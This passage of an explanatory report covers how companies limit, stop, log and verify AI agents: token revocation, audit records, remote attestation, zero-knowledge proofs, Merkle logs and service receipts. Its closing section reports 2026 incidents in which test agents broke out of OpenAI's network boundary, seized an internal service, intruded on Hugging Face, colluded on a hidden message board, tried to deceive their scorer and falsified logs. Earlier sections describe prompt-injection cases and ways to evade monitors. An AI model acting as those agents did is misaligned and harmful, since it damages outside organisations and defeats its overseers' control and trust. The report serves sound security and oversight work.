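| Reads any case and sends replies itself | All 20,000 customers' cases, any recipient | Sends private records to a stranger | Disclosure of any customer's records |
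| Reads any case, but a person approves each reply | All the cases, with recipients subject to approval | Reads any record, and discloses it if another route is open | Disclosure through another route or a careless approval |
| Reads only the open case, and a person approves each reply | One customer's case at a time | Reads that case, and discloses it if another route is open | Disclosure of one customer's records per ticket |

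OpenAI warns that approving the reply can't undo a read of sensitive data or prevent disclosure through another permitted path. For example, a misled agent could put a customer's details in a web search query. Restricting what the agent can read reduces the harm from every path, including those overlooked by the company deploying it.

The guide doesn't provide a scale for any of the measures, so two teams could assess the same agent differently. Maximum completed effect is also easy to underestimate. If the invoice agent can make payments under $1,000 without approval, it could make 90 payments of $900, for a total of $81,000. The company would need to limit the total as well as each payment.

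### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

Stopping an agent ends its process, while revoking its authority makes its credentials unusable. OpenAI treats these as separate operations because a company can do one without the other. Another service may still hold a valid token after the agent has stopped, and a bank transfer may go through after someone has revoked the credential used to start it.

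Suppose the invoice agent passes the records agent a token valid for 15 minutes at 10:00. At 10:02, an engineer notices a problem and halts the invoice agent. The records agent is still running, and its token will work for another 13 minutes unless somebody revokes it. In the Drift case, the thieves took just over three minutes to export Cloudflare's support cases.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) explains that how quickly revocation works depends on the type of token. Some tokens only refer to information held on the authorisation server. The service has to check these with the server at every request, so it detects a revocation at the next one. Other tokens are self-contained, so the service can read the permissions and expiry time from the token without contacting the server. This is faster, but the service won't detect a revocation unless the company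 adds another way to notify it.

Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived tokens as an alternative. They also note that a revocation may reach some servers later than others. If it takes two minutes to reach every server, revoking the token at 10:02 reduces the 13 minutes to two.

Token exchange can make the delay much longer. Jones and colleagues specify that an exchange doesn't closely link the new token to the old one, and that it is up to each implementation whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one. If the records agent exchanged its token at 10:14 for one that lasts 15 minutes, the new token would work until 10:29, 27 minutes after the halt. The authorisation server could prevent this by refusing to issue any token that outlasts the task, and by refusing all exchanges once someone has halted the task.

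Kasselman and colleagues recommend a system that notifies services of events such as a revoked session. A service that receives a notice must enforce it without undue delay, but subscribing to the notices is optional. Oswal and Cadeddu built a stop switch that their system checks every time an agent requests authorisation, so it takes effect at the agent's next action instead of when its credential expires. The switch can't stop a request that bypasses their checkpoint.

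OpenAI advises companies to revoke the narrowest authority that will contain the problem, so that other work can continue. It also advises them to hold response drills before giving agents broad autonomy. A drill could measure the authority that remains after an agent is halted. An engineer would halt a test agent at a known time, then keep trying its old tokens at every connected service and record when they stopped working at each one.

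### Records of the work

OpenAI's minimum set of records covers:

- who or what initiated the work, which agent did it, and the task
- the relevant context and policy, with sensitive content minimised or redacted
- the tool action and its destination
- the approvals required and the decisions to allow or block the action
- the result and its material effect
- links to the company's existing security records

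Kasselman and colleagues give a similar list but add the time, an ID linking related events, the risk information behind each decision, and any revocation and its cause. Without the time and the revocation, an investigator couldn't work out how long the records agent's token remained usable. But their list doesn't include the result of an action, so a company that met only their minimum might know that a service had allowed a payment without knowing whether the payment went through.

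The records come from different places. The last column below applies them to the attempted renewal.

| Source | What it can show | For the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of a service | The action attempted and the authority behind it | A payment to an approved vendor |
| Endpoint, the machine running the agent | The state of the agent and its software at the time | The expected software was running |
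| Harness | The apparent purpose and the credentials used | A warning that the subscription would lapse, and the plan to renew it |

Only the harness record clearly identifies the payment as a renewal. The gateway could identify it too if the company made the agent include an invoice number with every payment. The harness may also record why a "guardian agent", a second AI agent that evaluates requests for access, allowed the action. However, the harness is part of the agent's software, so an attacker who controls the machine may be able to falsify its records. The gateway's record would still show the payment.

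### When the provider runs the agent

If a customer runs its own agent, it controls the runtime, the credentials and the access rules. The model provider supplies the model's output and processes the data the customer sends. If the provider also runs the harness, it takes on much of the responsibility for securing the platform and keeping customers' data separate. The customer still decides who may use the agent, what it may access and when it needs approval. A provider that stores credentials has to protect them, but the customer has to limit what those credentials permit and check that the limits work.

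The customer can see the requests that reach its own systems, the tokens its own authorisation server issues and the approvals its employees give. It can also run the connector between the provider's agent and its internal systems. OpenAI says this connector remains the customer's even when a remote agent starts the request. The connector's log is therefore a record the provider can't edit.

The customer has to trust the provider about most of what happens on the provider's side. It can't verify which version of the harness ran, whether the provider's staff used a stored credential, whether the harness log is complete, or whether a stop command ended every process. Attestation could replace some of this trust with evidence. OpenAI advises security teams to find out what evidence a provider can supply, but its guide doesn't specify what OpenAI's own services supply. A customer should get this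 information in writing before it connects an agent to anything important.

Even the customer's own logs may not identify the agent. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes platforms where employees create agents for a chat channel or a code repository. These employees usually can't issue credentials for other services, so all of a company's agents on the platform share one credential, and the service receiving their requests can't identify which agent sent them. Carleton works at Anthropic but presents the draft as exploratory and not as the company's position.

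Carleton proposes that the platform sign a short-lived statement for each agent, with a permanent identifier that it never reuses for another agent. The authorisation server would accept a previously unknown agent if a trusted platform had signed its statement. By contrast, the Five Eyes agencies want systems to refuse any agent that is missing from a registry. Carleton's approach suits platforms that create agents constantly, but the customer relies on the platform to identify each agent correctly. Most sections of the draft, including the one on tracing actions to agents, are still placeholders.

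To retire an agent, the platform would stop signing statements for it. The agent could keep working until its last statement and any token obtained with it had expired. The statement in Carleton's example is valid for five minutes, so with a 15-minute access token, the agent could continue for up to 20 minutes after the platform retired it.

### The cost of narrower authority

Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that their checkpoint delays every request and needs an extra program alongside each workload. They don't report the length of the delay, and OpenAI's guide contains no measurements either. At an assumed 50 milliseconds per check, the support desk's 3,000 daily calls would take two and a half minutes longer in total, which hardly matters. But an agent that made 200 calls while a user waited would add ten seconds to the wait.

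Outages could be more serious, because Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses requests when its checkpoint isn't working. This is safer than allowing everything, but it stops legitimate work. A checkpoint available 99.9 per cent of the time would still be down for almost nine hours a year.

Approvals take up people's attention. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. "Renew the document-signing contract for a year" gives Dana a better chance of spotting the problem than "Allow payment?" Kasselman and colleagues add that a click in the agent's own window isn't sufficient authorisation, and that the authorisation server has to confirm it, for example by sending a request to the user's phone. This prevents a misled agent from inventing an approval, but the user can still grant one without reading it. The 95 per cent approval rate in the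 Cloud Security Alliance's healthcare example doesn't show how often that happens. Kasselman and colleagues also admit that the protocol they suggest for these confirmations doesn't work well for approvals in the middle of a task, such as the one for Dana's renewal.

Detailed records can also invade people's privacy. The paragraph that explains ticket 311 came from a customer, and the company may want to redact it. OpenAI suggests keeping references and information about decisions instead of collecting all the content. The company could log the ticket number and leave the text in the ticketing service, but this works only if nobody edits or deletes the ticket. Kasselman and colleagues advise against logging complete tokens because anyone who copied the log might be able to use them.

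The checks themselves can expose data. For example, the policy engine needs the recipient's name to enforce a rule about who may receive a payment. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that denying actions by default does not limit how much information the engine receives. When an agent attempts an undefined action, their system records only the parameter names, not their values.

Someone also has to describe the task precisely enough for software to enforce it. Kasselman and colleagues call the task a "mission" and expect it to be written in ordinary language. The mission has to be translated into permissions before the agent requests access, but the draft doesn't specify how. "Pay invoice 4471 once, up to $1,200" is easy to translate, but "Keep invoice processing running" is harder because a reasonable translation might include renewing the subscription. The authorisation server could then issue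 every token correctly and still permit the renewal.

Oswal and Cadeddu's customers can build their rules gradually. The system refuses an undefined action and shows the attempt to an operator, who decides whether to define the action so that a policy can allow it. Useful work may have to wait for that decision. A refused agent may retry repeatedly, so the system keeps one entry for each type of action instead of one for each attempt.

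OpenAI's coding agent example avoids some of this work. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request (a proposed change for others to review), but it can't merge the change. If the repository contains instructions to install unapproved software and disable a security test, the repository's rules block both. The developer doesn't have to list the right files in advance, because the fix has no effect on the product until a reviewer accepts it. This arrangement takes little extra work in software development, where teams already review changes before merging them. For payments and emails, the company may first have to build a way to hold them for review.

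## Attestation and tamper-evident logs as evidence for outsiders

After Dana's company pays invoice 4471, it can show a supplier or a regulator its policies, tokens and logs, but the outsider has to trust that nobody edited them. Cryptography can replace some of this trust. There are three claims that an outsider might want proved:

- **Identity:** the invoice agent sent the request, and not some other program.
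- **Authorisation:** the company's policy allowed this particular payment at the time.
- **Execution:** the payment that went through is the one the policy allowed.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Toward cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argue that each claim needs its own evidence. A genuine credential identifies the agent but doesn't show whether it may pay a particular invoice, and proof that the company allowed a $1,200 payment doesn't show where the money went. In an early draft for the IETF, Sharif also asks which agent acted, whether it had authority, and whether someone else can verify the evidence independently. The last question applies to every kind of evidence.

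### Proving authorisation without revealing the reasons

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández hypothesise that an authorisation decision can be expressed as a mathematical relation that a verifier can check. The relation links the agent, the exact request, the circumstances and the policy. To keep some of the facts behind the decision private, they use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the invoice agent could prove to a bank that a payment is within the company's limit without disclosing the limit.

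The proof relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. The verifier sees a public statement x, which contains the agent's identifier, hashes of the request and its circumstances, the policy version, a number for one-time use and the time. The agent keeps the private data w, including its secret key and the full request. The relation R(x, w) holds only if four conditions are all true:

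R = BindPrincipal ∧ BindRequest ∧ BindContext ∧ SatisfyPolicy

The first three conditions prevent someone from reusing a proof for a different agent, a different request or different circumstances. The fourth requires the request to satisfy the policy.

The working prototype covers less, leaving out the circumstances and the policy version. It proves that the agent holds the secret behind its identifier, that its plan matches a published hash, and that the plan and some private attributes satisfy one fixed policy. A gateway separately rejects proofs that have expired or already been used.

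In 20 runs on a desktop processor, preparing the data took an average of 62 milliseconds, generating the proof took 352 milliseconds, and verifying it took 309 milliseconds. Each proof was 805 bytes. The timings include starting the program for each step, so a version that runs continuously should be faster. At the measured speed, a separate proof for each of the support desk's 3,000 daily calls would take about 36 minutes of computing. If an agent made 200 calls while a user waited, the proofs would add almost two and a half minutes to the wait.

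These figures may still understate how long the full relation takes to prove. The timed version had only 531 constraints, which are the equations the proof covers. SHA-256, the hash function the paper specifies for the plan, normally needs tens of thousands of constraints on its own, so the timed version probably didn't compute it inside the proof.

The paper describes its research agenda as falsifiable but doesn't list results that would refute the hypothesis. An attacker who got the gateway to accept a proof for a forbidden request, or who reused one agent's proof for another, would have broken a particular design, but somebody could then build a better one. It would be more damaging to find that most of the policies organisations need can't be written as equations, or that proving them takes too long to be practical. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández leave both questions open.

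Even a perfect proof covers only the policy as encoded, which may differ from what the company intended. Circumstances can also change between the check and the payment. Because the proof is made before the agent acts, it can't show what the agent did. To show that, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest evidence from the machine that runs the agent, or receipts of what it executed.

### Remote attestation, step by step

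Remote attestation lets an outsider check what software a distant machine is running. It often uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's own operating system can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes it for showing applicants how a funding body's AI system judged them. A check has four steps:

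1. As the machine loads the software, the hardware computes a hash of it, known as the measurement.
2. The verifier sends the machine a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the number with its own secret key. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine processor.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the number, then compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the hash of the approved software.

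The random number stops the operator from altering the software and then presenting an old report. The reference value matters just as much. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this technology for agents, notes that the evidence is useful only to the extent that the recipient can interpret it. A matching hash could show that Dana's company runs version 8.2 of its harness, but that is of little use to outsiders if none of them has examined that version.

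The recipient can get help with this work. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) outlines the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, which separates the attester, the verifier and the relying party. Dana's supplier could be the relying party and accept the verdict of a verifier who has studied the harness. Another source of evidence is a trusted platform module. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, describes it as a separate chip that records how the machine started and how its owner configured it.

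The measurement covers only the software inside the protected area, not external tools, and a model on a provider's servers would need its own attestation. Prompt injection does not change the measurement because it alters what the model reads, not the program, so the support agent's harness would have had the same hash before and after ticket 311.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies attestation to guardrails, the checks meant to keep an agent safe. A customer could use the attestation to confirm that a company ran the filter it promised, although the filter might still miss an attack.

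### Checking behaviour on shared supercomputers

Li and colleagues describe a "hijacked authorized agent", which has valid credentials but follows an attacker's instructions. In response, they propose "behavioral attestation", in which their system, AEGIS, repeatedly checks an agent's actions against the written profile of its task.

The assumed attacker can plant instructions in shared data files, in a temporary folder on a multi-user machine, or in a compromised tool. The attacker may also coordinate several agents, so that one leaves data in a shared folder and another sends it out. The attacker doesn't start with administrator access and can't compromise the central verifier, the AI provider or the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines.

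On each machine, a probe in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, connects to the network or sends data over it, or starts a program. A collector signs this evidence once a second and sends it to the verifier. The verifier compares it with the profile and also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent reading a file that another has just written. Depending on the severity of what it finds, AEGIS can slow the job, revoke access to files, suspend the job, or end it and revoke its credentials.

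On a real machine, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in each of three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. The researchers started each attack halfway through the one-second interval, so the delay mostly reflects their timing. The amount of data that left first looks reassuringly small until one compares it with the payloads in their controlled tests:

| Attack | Sent before detection on the real machine (median) | Sent in the controlled test |
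|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a shared file | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| Instructions in a temporary folder | 50 bytes | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool | 519 bytes | 519 bytes |
| Several agents together | 503 bytes | 521 bytes |

If the payloads were the same in both settings, AEGIS detected most of the attacks only after all the data had been sent. A connection carrying 100 megabits a second could send about 6 megabytes in half a second. Detecting an attack that late is still far better than noticing it days later, as Cloudflare did.

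In the controlled tests, scanning network traffic for leaks, auditing file access and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four attacks. Analysing each agent separately caught none. Li and colleagues designed both the attacks and the comparison, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. The verifier used less than 0.055 per cent of the processor's time at the one-second interval, but file reads took 28 per cent longer in a worst-case test that did little but read files.

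AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions, but with so small a sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, or around 210 false alarms a day on the support desk. The system also can't prevent the first harmful action, and it allows anything the profile wrongly permits.

The biggest weakness for outsiders is that Li and colleagues assume the kernel, collector and scheduler are trustworthy. Software that the site controls signs the evidence, not with a key that a chip maker certifies. A site can use AEGIS to police its own agents, but an outsider would have to trust the site's administrators not to falsify the reports. Remote attestation might help by showing that the machine started with an unmodified kernel and collector, but the experiments don't test AEGIS with remote attestation.

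### One entry among a million

A tamper-evident log lets anyone who checks it detect later changes or deletions. In the simplest design, a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. Oswal and Cadeddu use a hash chain to record their system's authorisation decisions. The drawback is that checking an old entry against the latest hash requires working through every entry in between.

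Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, used a Merkle tree to make this much shorter. In a log with four entries, A to D, the operator hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, which is called the root:

h(AB) = H(h(A), h(B))

h(CD) = H(h(C), h(D))

root = H(h(AB), h(CD))

To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies C, h(D) and h(AB). The verifier hashes C, combines that hash with h(D) to get h(CD), then combines h(CD) with h(AB). If the final hash matches a root she already trusts, C is in the log. She doesn't need to see A, B or D.

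Each extra level doubles the capacity of the tree but adds only one hash to the proof. A log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, which would take the support agent almost a year of calls to fill, has 20 levels. Proving that it contains a particular entry therefore takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. With a hash chain, the same proof would take about half a million hashes on average, or 17 megabytes.

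### One history for everyone

An operator could still replace the whole log and publish a new root. A consistency proof guards against this by showing that the new log begins with the old one. Suppose a log of four entries grows to eight with the addition of E to H. The new root is H(old root, h(EFGH)), so someone who kept the old root needs only h(EFGH) to check the new one. If the operator had changed any of the first four entries, hashing the old root with h(EFGH) would not produce the new root. Other log sizes take a few more hashes, but the number grows as slowly as it does in a proof for a single entry.

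Checking that a log only grows doesn't stop an operator from keeping two logs, one for customers and one for regulators. Each group would see a log that passes the check, and neither would discover the other log unless they compared roots. Outside witnesses do this comparison for them. A witness remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking that the new log extends the old one. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

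If readers require signatures from 4 of 5 witnesses, two conflicting versions of the log would need 8 signatures in total, so at least 3 witnesses would have to sign both. In general, if readers require k of n signatures, an operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses to get both versions accepted, which is only one witness when readers require 3 of 5.

Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator with access to both their database and its signing keys could rewrite the record and sign it again. Without witnesses, only someone who had kept an earlier export would have evidence of the change. Oswal and Cadeddu also admit that one of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while its status showed as ready. An outsider should therefore sometimes submit a falsified record and confirm that the verifier rejects it.

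### Entries that were never written

A log can pass every integrity check and still contain false entries, because hashing protects an entry only after it is written. An agent might record that it posted a reply when the call had failed. It might also leave out an action, and the remaining entries would still pass. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes a log's integrity, which hashes and signatures protect, from its completeness, and argues that an agent's own log can't establish completeness.

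Zhao illustrates this with invented records from a firm whose agent emails documents. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. An auditor first has to make the claim precise: before the agent sent any email with an attachment outside the firm in March 2026, a signed-in person approved it in a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each keep a separate record.

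| What the auditor finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| The configuration includes an approval step | Nothing about March, because a configuration doesn't record emails |
| For email 19, all three records agree | That email complied, but the auditor still has to match all the others |
| Email 23 has a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no grant on the server | The claim is false, provided the server's log is complete |
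| Email 31 names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Nobody can tell whether that email complied |

One properly documented exception disproves the claim, but confirming it takes a complete record. Even then, the auditor can't tell what the person who clicked "confirm" understood. The log entries also need enough detail to compare. Zhao notes that the minimum log fields proposed by Kasselman and colleagues include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient.

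### Records kept by the receiving service

Records kept by the services an agent calls, such as the mail gateway, are valuable because the agent didn't write them. A reviewer can compare them with the agent's own log to find actions that happened but weren't logged by the agent, and logged actions that either failed to reach the service or never happened.

If the support agent had left the 25 extra look-ups out of its log for the day of ticket 311, the log would contain 3,000 calls, but the ticketing service's record would contain 3,025. Comparing the two would reveal the omission. It would also expose someone using a stolen credential, as the Drift thieves did.

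*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol that turns a service's record of an agent's calls into evidence the agent's owner can verify. When a service receives a call, it creates a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of what it received and returned. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in a public Merkle log with outside witnesses. The owner's encryption key is part of the agent's signed authorisation token, which prevents an attacker from redirecting the receipts. The owner can later find, verify and decrypt the receipts without relying on the agent or the company running it.

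The receipts cover only services that take part. If an agent sends data to an attacker's server, no receipt will exist. A service could also collude with the agent's operator and sign a false receipt. Comparing records from several independent services makes that harder, because more services would have to collude.

### Ticket 311 with every proof in place

If the support desk had used all of these methods on the day of ticket 311, with proofs that covered each call, an investigator would have had the following evidence:

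| Evidence | What it would establish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | The machine started with the approved harness | The instruction hidden in the ticket |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The encoded policy allowed each look-up | Whether the ticket called for it |
| Merkle log with witnesses | Nobody changed the log afterwards | Calls that the agent never logged |
| Receipts from the ticketing service | The service received all 3,025 calls | Anything sent elsewhere, and the reason for each call |

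Every check would pass, although the 25 extra look-ups fell outside the agent's task. The checks would catch them only if the policy included the task. If it allowed look-ups only for the customer who wrote the open ticket, the agent couldn't produce valid proofs for the other 25, and a gateway could refuse the calls. Some rules are much harder to express, including one of Zhao's examples, that the agent "discloses no identifying information", because it depends on the meaning of the text.

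### What companies could buy in 2026

Commercial use seems to have been limited. Figuera wrote in May 2026 that every commercial product for observing agents collected its records from the agent, the software running it or a proxy that the operator controlled. The examples were Langfuse, LangSmith, Helicone, Braintrust and AgentOps. Figuera was promoting a rival approach, and one person's survey may have missed something. But the newer systems in that survey, which do sign their records, mostly leave the signing to the operator's side too:

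| System | Who signs the record | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | The platform running the agent | Open specification |
| Pipelock | A separate program that the operator runs next to the agent | Available, with independent witnesses planned |
| Attested Intelligence | A proxy on the operator's side | Available |
| Signet | The agent's side and the server providing the tool | Available, without a public log |
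| Oswal and Cadeddu's system | The vendor's key-management service | A few private pilots, with a published tool for checking records offline |
| Sello | The service that receives the call | Protocol design with small-scale speed tests |

Remote attestation is easier to buy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) mentions Azure Confidential VMs and Google Cloud Confidential Computing, and NVIDIA offers protected processing on AI chips. A company that runs its own agent could use these products to attest the machine, but providers of ready-made agents may not give customers such evidence. OpenAI's guide leaves customers to find out what a provider can supply.

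Figuera also sees no commercial reason for services to issue receipts today, because issuing them takes extra work and mostly benefits the agent's owner. A large customer could make receipts a condition of its contract, but a small one probably couldn't.

### Cost, privacy and dependence on chip makers

Hashes and signatures take little computation, but signing every record before the agent may proceed can create a queue. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a system that stores the record, lets the agent continue and signs shortly afterwards. This is faster but leaves a brief period when someone could alter the record without trace. Zero-knowledge proofs take more computation. Proving a whole plan once instead of each call separately would reduce the computation, but the company would then need better evidence that the agent kept to the plan.

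A public log raises privacy concerns because it is permanent and anyone can read it. Sello's encryption hides the contents of a receipt, but the unencrypted part identifies the service's key and includes a hash of the agent's token. An observer could therefore count how often an agent used a particular service with the same token. Changing tokens frequently would make this pattern harder to follow. An owner who loses the decryption key can no longer read any of the old receipts.

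Remote attestation depends on chip makers to certify keys and build secure processors. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that manufacturers have favoured low overhead over resistance to physical attacks. This matters most when the party under suspicion has the machine in its own building. Renting the machine from a cloud provider removes that party's physical access, but the customer then has to trust the provider as well as the chip maker. *AI Identity* describes a system called CrossGuard that lets protected areas on Intel and AMD processors verify each other, so a company isn't tied to one manufacturer. Each machine's evidence still depends on the manufacturer of its processor.

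Zero-knowledge proofs don't need special processors, but the prototype's method relies on a trusted setup, and anyone who kept the secret values from that setup could forge proofs. Receipts from the receiving service need neither special hardware nor a trusted setup. As a simpler first step, the support desk could download the ticketing service's call log every night and compare it with the agent's own.

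## What outside investigators learned from the 2026 agent incidents

In 2026, several AI companies discovered that agents in their tests had got into other organisations' systems. The companies had expected their limits on the agents to hold, but they didn't, so the incidents show who found out, when, and from which records. Outsiders have most closely examined the case involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

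### What OpenAI believed

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't plan to release. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran the tests without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. Each agent ran in its own container, behind a network boundary that OpenAI controlled separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

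The network boundary and the isolation both failed. OpenAI's account, *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), shows that its staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an unsanctioned message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the agents exchanging messages, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after a shared internal service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. The incident response leaders still didn't realise how important the message board was.

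On 6 July, the replacement rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the public internet. The three rejections were evidence that the replacement would reject some requests, but not that it would reject all of them.

The intrusion at Hugging Face began on 11 July, two weeks after the June alert and more than six weeks after the observations in May. OpenAI's monitoring had produced usable evidence, and staff had read it, but they let the run continue in June. In July, they treated the takeover as a security incident and blocked the weaknesses they had found, but this didn't contain the agents once testing resumed. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

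OpenAI has since introduced a stricter rule. If the on-call teams can't show that a severe alert is false within 30 minutes of its arrival, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also claims its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An outsider could test that claim by running the July records through the monitor.

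### Two companies match their records

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had by then told law enforcement that an autonomous agent was responsible, but didn't know whose it was. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

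On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from an ExploitGym run, but nothing yet connected those requests to Hugging Face.

The two companies connected their findings on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face about credentials they had found among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. The credentials belonged to Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. These three matches made coincidence implausible, and OpenAI announced its role the next day.

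Neither company could have established this alone. Hugging Face's records showed what the intruder had done, and OpenAI's showed whose agents had held the credentials. Combining them meant comparing an agent's records with the receiving service's, which people did by hand a week after the damage.

Hugging Face's records contained less evidence of why the agents had come. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical post-mortem, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. He could infer this from the agent's conduct, but OpenAI held the agents' recorded reasoning.

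### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to read that reasoning. They spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed. They excluded the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. As a result, the public has only OpenAI's account of how its staff handled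 the June and July alerts. METR attributes its details about the outage and the rebuilt service to OpenAI.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but it agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms. METR states at the start of the report that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The private version quoted the models' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others.

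METR also discloses that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it considered whether its choices would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It stands by its conclusions, but a team that depends on a company's invitation will always face this pressure.

The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims, so the two documents are separate accounts with some shared material. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the same joint report posted on Redwood's website, so it isn't a third account.

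### What the investigators could confirm

For the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, which METR pointed out left gaps. Before the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. Together, the two sets contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts. OpenAI also supplied 1.2 million entries from the board, many of them fragments of larger files.

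To check for missing agents, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Because many transcripts were incomplete, they estimated that they could see a little over 90 per cent of it. This is a better check of completeness than an agent's log alone, although OpenAI supplied both of the records they compared.

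METR reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

The transcripts also show how the agents understood their tasks, which access logs usually don't. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued because the "task [was] impossible" and its "peers" were already doing it. In the earlier notation, both agents knew that their actions were outside T. The investigators searched every transcript for agents that thought about warning a person and found between three and six, none of which warned anyone.

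OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions to the benchmark, but METR concludes that most wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. About 60 were mainly motivated by understanding or reaching the scorer, and about 30 by the solutions and attempts. These figures are rough because an AI model made the classifications and the investigators had no time to inspect them closely. However, METR had read far more of the agents' reasoning than Hugging Face could.

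### What they couldn't confirm

The records themselves were open to doubt, because agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts METR read. Every falsification the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, and they looked for subtler ones but found none. OpenAI says that no manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified transcripts unless OpenAI means different records.

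Agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board by 19 July, but OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but can't rule it out. A copy stored elsewhere as the messages arrived would have shown whether they did. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them, and they had exact times for only 20 actions to check their method against.

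The three investigators had six days to examine 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the pieces of words that a model processes). They couldn't read that much themselves, so they gave most of the reading to assistant agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The assistants wrote more than a thousand pages and made errors that the team didn't catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data for a chart. Another failed to make clear that an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR saw no sign that the assistants lied but isn't confident it would have noticed.

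This affects some of METR's findings more than others. Anyone with the same data could recount the names and messages with ordinary software, but a claim about what agents rarely thought depends on an assistant having recognised every instance.

The investigators couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. Their investigation also didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

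### Test machines that were online

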